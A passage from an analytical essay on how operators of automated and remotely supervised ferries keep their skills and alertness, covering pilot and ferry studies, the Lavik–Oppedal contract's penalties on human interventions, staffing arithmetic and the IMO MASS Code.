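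Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. The pilots had kept their ability to notice a problem much better than their ability to diagnose it. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but when one heading indicator drifted, only ten of the 16 checked it against another and only nine worked out the problem. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight of those set it off at least four times.

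An experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about every two minutes or so, except during the failures. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep the skill depends on whether they follow along while the automation navigates or think about something else. This is plausible, but the study had 16 pilots and no earlier test of them, so some may always have been more easily distracted and more prone to error.

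If ship officers are similar, they will keep the skill of holding a course for longer than the habit of working out which ships have to give way and when the next turn is due. An officer who steers a crossing manually while the planning tool still draws the route would then mostly practise holding a course, the skill that lasts longer. On a quiet day, she should also turn off the suggested route and work out the crossing herself.

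The navigators in the Norwegian study still worried about their handling skills. On the *Korsvika*, where they use the automation for 50–70% of crossings, one navigator said that the crew steer by hand at least twice a shift to avoid forgetting how. Another said that this is now in the company's written procedures, and that anyone back from holiday may steer for the whole shift. On the other ferry, which Veitch and colleagues call the *Vikhammer*, the crew use the automation for almost every crossing, partly because they have to keep energy use down. One navigator there had not regularly steered by hand for a year and a half. The crew might still steer by hand with an ambulance aboard, so a navigator could be out of practice on an urgent crossing.

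Veitch and colleagues infer from these accounts that skill may start to fade within days. The pilots' results make this doubtful for basic handling, at least among people who once learned it thoroughly. But no one tested the navigators, and "getting the feel of it again" may mean regaining confidence more than ability. Berthing a large ferry in a crosswind also takes more judgement than holding an aircraft on course. A company could settle much of this by comparing how closely its navigators follow the planned track when berthing after a week, a month and a year without practice.

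### Can a simulator replace manual crossings?

A simulator is better than a manual crossing for practising rare failures. An officer who steers across a calm fjord twice a shift gets no practice at spotting a sailing boat that the software has missed, because she is already steering. A monthly one-hour simulator session with four failures would give her 48 a year, far more than she would meet at work.

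Simulated failures have to vary. In the airline study, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar cases. Some exercises should also contain no failure, or the officer will learn to expect failures only in the simulator.

Whether simulator practice can maintain handling skills depends on where the operator works. An officer on the bridge feels the ferry heel and the engines respond, and few simulators reproduce this well. An operator ashore already works from screens, so her simulator can use the same desk, with the same delays and the same gaps in the camera view, though the simulated ferry may not behave like the real one in wind and current. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators may maintain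 the thinking skills needed for flying, but no comparable study has tested ferry operators who practise only in a simulator against others who practise only on the water.

A monthly simulator session cannot, however, keep an operator alert during a given watch. The benefit that Parasuraman and colleagues found came from manual work in the middle of the monitoring period. Simulator sessions can therefore replace many of the manual crossings that a company schedules to preserve skill, but not the periods of real work that it schedules to restore attention.

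Practice of either kind can also only maintain a skill the operator already has. The pilots had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. An operator who joins a remote centre and has never berthed a ferry needs a long period of manual training first.

### What ferry crews still do

The *Korsvika*'s crew have plenty of real work, mainly because the automation cannot avoid collisions. Small boats are the biggest problem, because the people in them may not know the rules or may underestimate the ferry's speed. When another vessel has to pass ahead, the navigator presses "MANUAL", pulls back the thrusters, lets the vessel go by and presses "AUTO CROSS" to resume. A second person always keeps watch on the bridge. The navigators also talk to the traffic centre and the deck crew, and watch the loading.

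Some operators take over for reasons the designers did not plan for. In a strong wind, one navigator steers a little north and then a little south across the waves, so that the ferry rolls less and passengers don't fall. This also gives him practice in rough conditions.

Developers are working on software that would recognise and avoid other vessels. If it works, the crew will lose the task that now does most to keep them looking out of the window. The company would then have to deliberately replace some of the involvement that this task provides.

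MF *Estelle* is a small passenger ferry on a canal in central Stockholm. Its only crew member starts each crossing, and the ferry then lifts its ramp, crosses and docks by itself. For *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025) watched three mariners carry out rescue drills with a floating life vest in place of a person.

In two of the drills, the operator worked alone, with a safety officer on the telephone. He had to steer to the vest and then walk out to the rescue gate. By the time he got there, the vest had drifted away, so he went back and forth several times. In one attempt, he forgot to cut the power, and the system that holds the ferry in position restarted the thrusters, which pushed the vest away.

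In the third drill, a colleague played a remote operator by steering from the bridge with the windows covered. This let the person on deck stay at the gate. But the "remote" operator had trouble finding the vest on the cameras. His colleague called out its bearing and distance, and they still needed several attempts. A real operator ashore would have had less information, because this one could feel the ferry move. Three drills are too few to show which arrangement is faster.

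The mariners said afterwards that they preferred to manoeuvre by hand in an emergency. A crew may need this skill even when the navigation system is working, for example to pick someone out of the water. The formula for f and h counts only automation failures, so it undervalues manual practice on any ferry whose crew may have to make such a rescue.

### Useful work and busywork

There is little reason to think that giving a bored operator just any task will help. *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots flew simulated landings with different amounts of automation and wind. The time they took to detect a failure did not simply rise or fall with their workload. More work therefore does not guarantee faster detection, and some kinds of work will slow it down.

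*Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre* (Barthelsson and Sagefjord, 2017) describes standard watchkeeping practice, in which the officer checks the course, position and speed at frequent intervals and takes on no duties that would interfere with the watch. A reasonable test for any new task is whether it would leave the operator better prepared to take control in the next minute.

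| Task | Would it help her take control? |
|---|---|
| Checking the position against a source that the autopilot does not use | Yes, it could have exposed the *Royal Majesty*'s error |
| Predicting the ferry's next turn, then checking the display | Yes, a wrong answer shows that she has lost track of the plan |
| Copying the displayed position into a log | Hardly, because a false position is just as easy to copy |
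| Pressing a button to show that she is awake | No, though it may wake her |
| Answering general-knowledge questions | No, and she has to look away from the ferry |

Even a relevant task may not maintain the kind of readiness a company wants. In the Liverpool simulator, reporting the ship's position every few minutes did not help people see another ship sooner. Operators probably need to spend some time looking for boats to get better at finding them. On the *Estelle*, the operators started telling the person ashore each step of the rescue as they did it, although the procedure did not require this. They said it helped them follow the steps and let the listener notice if they missed one. An operator supervising a crossing could do the same when the ferry changes course, with almost no extra effort.

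Whether to add artificial boats to the live display is harder to judge. They would give the operator something to look for and let the company measure how well she finds them, but she might stop a ferry full of passengers for a boat that isn't there, or mistake a real boat for a test. Using recorded traffic on a separate screen would avoid both dangers, provided that a colleague watched her ferries meanwhile.

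## Contracts, staffing and rules

The navigators on the *Korsvika* can steer by hand twice a shift because their company allows it. People who never enter the control room largely decide whether an officer practises, how long she keeps watch and who covers for her. One Norwegian ferry contract now sets a price for some of those decisions.

### The Lavik–Oppedal contract

The E39 highway crosses the Sognefjord by ferry between Lavik and Oppedal. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration (Statens vegvesen) put the route out to tender under rules that give 60 of 100 points to price, 30 to automation and 10 to feasibility (*Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik ‐ Oppedal*, 2024). The assessors favoured as little human intervention as possible, but they also considered how robust the system was and what the control centre ashore could do. A bid that scored 20% below the best on automated navigation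 lost two points, the same as for a price 3.3% above the lowest. The crew's ability to take over was not a separate criterion, although bidders had to submit a safety philosophy and an early hazard analysis.

The winner, Fjord1 (2024), announced that it would run four ferries from 2026 to 2034, automate 23 functions and build a control centre on land. The company receives a fixed payment and the administration keeps the fares, so Fjord1 cannot earn back a penalty by selling more tickets.

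Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, one of the researchers behind the Trondheim experiment, describe the penalties in a Teknisk Ukeblad opinion article, *Griper kapteinen inn når en selvkjørende ferge feiler?* The company has to log every human intervention. From 2027, at least 10% of departures, and five consecutive days, must pass without one. By 2034 the requirement rises to 80% of departures and 20 consecutive days. If the company falls too far short, it loses NOK 12 million, and the deduction grows each year, to a possible total of NOK 240 million. The tender rules provide for sanctions if automation commitments are broken but leave the details to the contract and an annex, so the only source for these amounts here is the two researchers' article.

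The service was due to start on 1 September 2026. Maritimt Magasin's *New milestone for autonomous ferries in full-scale operation* reports that the shipyard had launched all four ferries by then. Workboat365 dates automatic crossing and docking to 2027 and autonomous navigation to 2028, so the first target applies a year before the ferries can navigate autonomously. If steering around a small boat counts as an intervention, going five days without one in 2027 will depend partly on other traffic on the fjord.

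### For and against the targets

When the parties signed, Dag Hole, the administration's ferry director, said the administration has a tradition of using its purchasing power to speed up change. It had earlier done so with zero-emission ferries. Statens vegvesen's *Tidlig invitasjon Dialogkonferanse digitalisering og automatisering i ferjedriften* (2021) links ferry automation to the administration's general goals, which include easier travel, better value for money, lower emissions and no deaths or serious injuries in traffic. Staffing is another reason to automate. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reports that crew shortages and rules on rest periods lead to many cancelled crossings.

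A target for daily use also has an advantage over a requirement to install equipment. A company could pass a demonstration with an automatic system and then leave it switched off, but it would then miss a target of using the system on 80% of departures. Unnecessary interventions can also do harm, as the cruise-ship scenario in Storfjorden showed.

Aalberg and Alsos find it understandable that the administration probably wanted to push companies to offer good enough technology. They expect any captain to intervene in clear danger, regardless of the consequences. But when the danger is unclear, they think the sanctions will make a captain wait for more evidence. They also point out that the log would include takeovers an officer makes only to keep up her skills or stay alert. In an interview for Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*,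 Aalberg concludes that companies should encourage crews to intervene when necessary.

The two researchers have some evidence for this. In their earlier work, pressure from ferry contracts affected crews' choices, such as whether to go a little faster to keep to the timetable. But this evidence doesn't establish that an officer would let a doubtful plan run because of a deduction from her employer's payment. The first target applies only from 2027, so there is no record from this route to test that claim.

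### What a penalty does to a doubtful case

The rule for a single decision is to intervene when the probability that the automation is wrong exceeds c / (c + L), where c is the loss from an unnecessary intervention and L is the harm that a needed one prevents. If L is 99 and c is 1, the threshold is 1%. If a penalty raises c to 11 for the officer, the officer's threshold rises to 11/110, or 10%.

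The effect depends on how often the officer's level of doubt about a plan falls between the two thresholds. The officer in the earlier example deals with 1,000 alerts, 50 of which need an intervention. Plans that look wrong to her are wrong 17% of the time, and plans that look sound are wrong 1.3% of the time. The last column counts the harm to everyone, at 99 for each dangerous plan she misses and 1 for each unnecessary intervention, because the penalty doesn't change how much a needless stop harms the passengers.

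| c as the officer sees it | Threshold | When she intervenes | Dangerous plans missed | Unnecessary interventions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | After every alert | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| 11 | 10% | When the plan looks wrong | 10 | 190 | 1,180 |
| 25 | 20% | Never | 50 | 0 | 4,950 |

The first increase removes 760 unnecessary interventions but lets ten dangerous plans through, so total harm rises by about a quarter. The second is much worse, because once c passes about 21, the officer stops intervening on alerts like these even when the plan looks wrong. In clear danger, where the probability is close to 100%, none of these penalties would change her decision, as Aalberg and Alsos expect.

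### A share of departures and a run of days

Under the contract, the company pays if it misses the target, rather than paying a fixed price for each intervention. One more intervention therefore costs nothing when the company is well above the target, but could cost millions when it is just short.

The hypothetical fjord ferry makes 40 crossings a day, so a target of 80% allows interventions on eight of them. If each officer steers two of her 13 crossings by hand for practice, that uses about six of the eight and leaves about two a day for small boats, bad weather and doubtful plans. The 10% target for 2027 would hardly restrict practice.

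The requirement for consecutive days is stricter. Twenty days on this ferry is 800 crossings, and a single intervention ends the run. Even if intervention is really needed on only one crossing in 1,000, the chance of completing the run without one is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%. The pressure not to intervene also grows as the run gets longer, because an officer who acts on a slight doubt on day 20 wipes out almost 800 successful crossings, compared with far fewer on day one.

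No one could practise ship handling during those 20 days either. Officers would probably keep their basic skills, but the company could no longer use periods of manual steering to restore an officer's attention during a watch.

### Other ways to count

Practice crossings are the easiest interventions to exempt because the company can schedule them and the administration can leave them out of the calculation. Removing six practice crossings leaves the ferry in the example with 34 crossings a day, and it may have interventions on six or seven of them, compared with two before. Practice would also no longer end a run.

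An exemption for safety interventions is harder to write. If it covers only interventions that prove necessary, it gives little protection in doubtful cases. The officer in the example makes 230 interventions when plans look wrong to her, and 190 of them would still count against the company. The exemption would have to cover any intervention based on a doubt that was reasonable given what she could see at the time. But a company could then describe every intervention as a safety matter, so someone independent would have to review a sample of the logs.

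The administration could also count only handovers, in which the automation requests help. Officers could then take over without adding to the count. However, the supplier would benefit from software that requests help less often, which is dangerous if it fails to do so when help is needed. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for clean departures would change little, because an officer whose takeover lost the bonus would still cost her company money.

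Another option is to test the automation separately. The administration could stage, say, 100 encounters with small boats, some in rain or partly hidden behind other vessels, and reduce the payment if the software handles too many badly. An officer's decisions on an ordinary crossing would then not affect the payment. Staged encounters cannot include every rare problem, so the administration would still need the daily log to find faults, but it could base deductions on the tests alone.

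### Watches, breaks and relief

A company's rosters also affect readiness. International rules give seafarers at least ten hours of rest in any 24. This limits fatigue but allows watches far longer than half an hour, after which Mackworth's observers began to miss noticeably more signals. Those who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the decline. However, they were watching a clock face in a laboratory, and a ferry operator has more to look at, so the results may not apply directly.

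Project Horizon, a European simulator study of conventional ships that ended in 2012, found that officers were sleepier when they worked six hours on and six off than four on and eight off. The experiments described earlier give much less guidance for people supervising vessels from shore. The Trondheim experiment was too short and the four-hour sessions involved drones, so a company can't use either to decide whether to change operators every two hours or every four.

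Short turns at the desk are expensive. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five and a half employees working 1,600 hours each. If two people alternate every half-hour, it takes 11 employees. The company can recover much of this cost if the person off the desk does other useful work, such as planning maintenance or practising in a simulator, though simulator practice may not be very restful.

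Shift changes need time too, because the new operator starts out of the loop. Bainbridge describes process operators who came in early for this reason. A 15-minute overlap on an eight-hour shift adds about 3% to staff hours. The change could take place while the ferry is at the berth, when little can go wrong with its navigation. With three ferries at sea, the operators could change over one vessel at a time. The evidence for an overlap is an old factory habit, and Bainbridge gives no measurements of how much it helped.

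### A second operator

Man and Persson visited ferries and control centres in the Nordic countries, and their study included 44 professionals, 27 of whom had a navigation background. One ferry company envisaged two navigators and an engineer supervising four to six vessels. At an existing centre, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet when a colleague is dealing with a critical event on one vessel. Participants thought this arrangement could be fragile with a larger fleet.

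Sharing vessels between two operators reduces waiting. In the earlier example, 32% of requests to an operator alone with three ferries had to wait, for an average of 2 minutes 20 seconds. Under the same assumptions, if two operators share six ferries (still three per person) and whoever is free takes the next request, 21% of requests wait, for an average of 1 minute 20 seconds.

The gain disappears if operators know each ferry less well and need an extra minute to catch up on every request. In that case, 37% of requests have to wait, more than with separate desks. Experienced mariners also warned Man and Persson about a "carryover effect", in which an operator applies what she knows about one vessel to another. A reasonable compromise is for each operator to follow three ferries and check her colleague's ferries often enough to be able to take over.

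A second person might also notice what the first one misses. If each misses 40% of failures and they work independently, both miss only 16%. But if they look at the same chart and each assumes that the other has checked it, both could miss nearly 40%. The *Royal Majesty* had several officers and lookouts, but the officers all relied on one false position. A second operator is therefore more useful if she watches the camera pictures while the first watches the radar. Among the studies described here, only the three rescue drills on the *Estelle* compared one operator with two on the water, and three drills are too few to show whether a second operator helps.

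### Staffing for the worst hour

In the 2026 opinion article *The MASS Code*, Ramidi argues that companies should plan for credible worst-case demand instead of average workload, since weather, traffic and technical faults can affect several ships at once. He offers no data, but the queueing example leads to the same advice. Man and Persson heard that power failures on one hybrid ferry had set off hundreds of alarms at once, and engineers on another ferry estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false.

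Suppose fog covers the fjord and all six ferries need help in the same minute. If the centre has two operators and each request takes two minutes, the first two ferries get help immediately, the next two wait two minutes and the last two wait four. Both waits are too long for a ferry that can safely wait only 90 seconds. The centre needs one operator for each ferry that cannot safely wait. That means three operators if three of the ferries are at the berth or can hold position in open water, and six if all of them are in traffic.

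A company can also reduce the demand by staggering departures so that only a few ferries are in the busy part of the fjord together, slowing ferries before the fog arrives, or cancelling some crossings. Or it can keep one more operator on duty. Staffing one post around the clock takes five and a half employees, so a spare operator shared by six ferries costs a little less than one salary per ferry.

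The spare operator's salary reduces the savings from cutting crew costs. One control-centre operator told Man and Persson that crews account for 50 to 60% of operating costs on short routes and that the business depends largely on cutting that expense. The rules still require crew on board, so for now a company may have to pay both the crew and the spare operator. It will be tempted to save on the spare operator, who has nothing to do on most days.

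### What the IMO code requires

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code on 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. According to an account in the National Law Review, a human master must remain responsible for the ship at all times and be able to intervene when necessary, but need not be aboard. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, describes the ability to intervene as a hard condition that a company cannot meet just by naming someone in a document. The ship's country of registration must certify the remote operations centre that controls the ship.

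"Able to intervene" could mean only that the master has a working data link, a set of controls and the authority to use them. It could also mean that she would usually succeed in time, which is what readiness means. A master who has not looked at a ship for an hour meets the first definition but perhaps not the second. One way an inspector could check the second is the condition T_DL > T_MR, which requires that the automation can keep the ship safe for longer than the operator needs to intervene.

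The code is voluntary and covers only cargo ships. Car ferries such as those between Lavik and Oppedal fall outside it and depend on national approval. Under the Norwegian tender rules, bidders could expect the maritime authority to ask for a description of operations, a hazard analysis, an analysis of how components could fail, and tests.

A binding version is some years away. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable:

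- *December 2026:* the committee's next session sets up a working group to develop a framework for a trial period, which the IMO calls the experience-building phase.
- *2028:* work on the mandatory code begins, using the results of that phase.
- *By 1 July 2030:* the IMO expects to adopt it.
- *1 January 2032:* it enters into force.

Companies that adopt the code now do not know what they will have to record during the trial, because the December session has not happened yet.

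### The US Coast Guard instruction

On 1 June 2026 the US Coast Guard issued a work instruction on unmanned, autonomous and remotely controlled vessels. It guides the officers who assess such operations in American ports and does not put the MASS Code into effect. Owners of unmanned systems should give the port's Coast Guard captain advance notice and be ready to discuss how people control the vessel, what operators do in an emergency, what training they have and how the vessel will comply with the collision regulations.

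The instruction is firmer for vessels that need a Coast Guard inspection certificate. The inspecting officer may not set a crew smaller than the legal minimum, however good the automation is. This removes much of what a company would save by moving its crew ashore. It also keeps someone on board who could see a sailing boat that the radar and camera have missed, if keeping a lookout is part of their job.

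The instruction also cites the collision regulations, which require a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. An operator ashore can keep that lookout only if cameras and microphones count as sight and hearing, and if she is watching and listening. With three ferries and one main screen, she could hardly do that for all three at once.

### Is there a measurable standard of readiness?

The code sets goals and expected performance but leaves others to decide how to meet them. Liam Talbot explains what this leaves open in *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published in October 2026 by IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers. Every automated system has a range of conditions in which it can work as intended, and the ship needs a safe fallback outside that range. Engineers and regulators still have to decide which weather marks the boundary, how the ship detects that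 it is approaching that boundary, and what evidence shows that the fallback is safe. Talbot considers the code's goal-based approach sensible because the code has to cover everything from small survey boats to large ships.

The code is unlikely to give a general figure for how quickly an operator must take over if the boundary of the automation is still undecided, because that time depends on the boundary. The National Law Review's account of the Coast Guard instruction mentions training and qualifications but no takeover time, test or pass mark. Both the code and the instruction make someone responsible for intervening, but neither appears to set a standard for how well that person must be able to do it.

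A regulator could, for example, require that operators take effective control before the deadline in at least 95% of unannounced drills. A centre that succeeded in 59 drills out of 59 would have shown this with 95% confidence, because a centre with a true success rate of 95% or less would have under a 5% chance of doing so. Twelve operators could complete enough drills by doing five each. Showing a 99% success rate with the same confidence would take 299 successes in a row. Such a test would measure the centre as a whole, so it could miss one weak operator among 11 good ones. It would also work only if the drills were as hard as real failures and operators didn't expect them.

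Ramidi suggests that owners use the voluntary period to record near misses, false alarms and how often operators intervene. The intervention rate is hard to interpret when a contract penalises interventions. A ferry with a low rate may have excellent automation, or its officers may have learned to avoid intervening. Someone would have to review the crossings on which nobody intervened to find out, as the experts did in the Storfjorden experiment, but those crossings count as successes under the Lavik–Oppedal targets.
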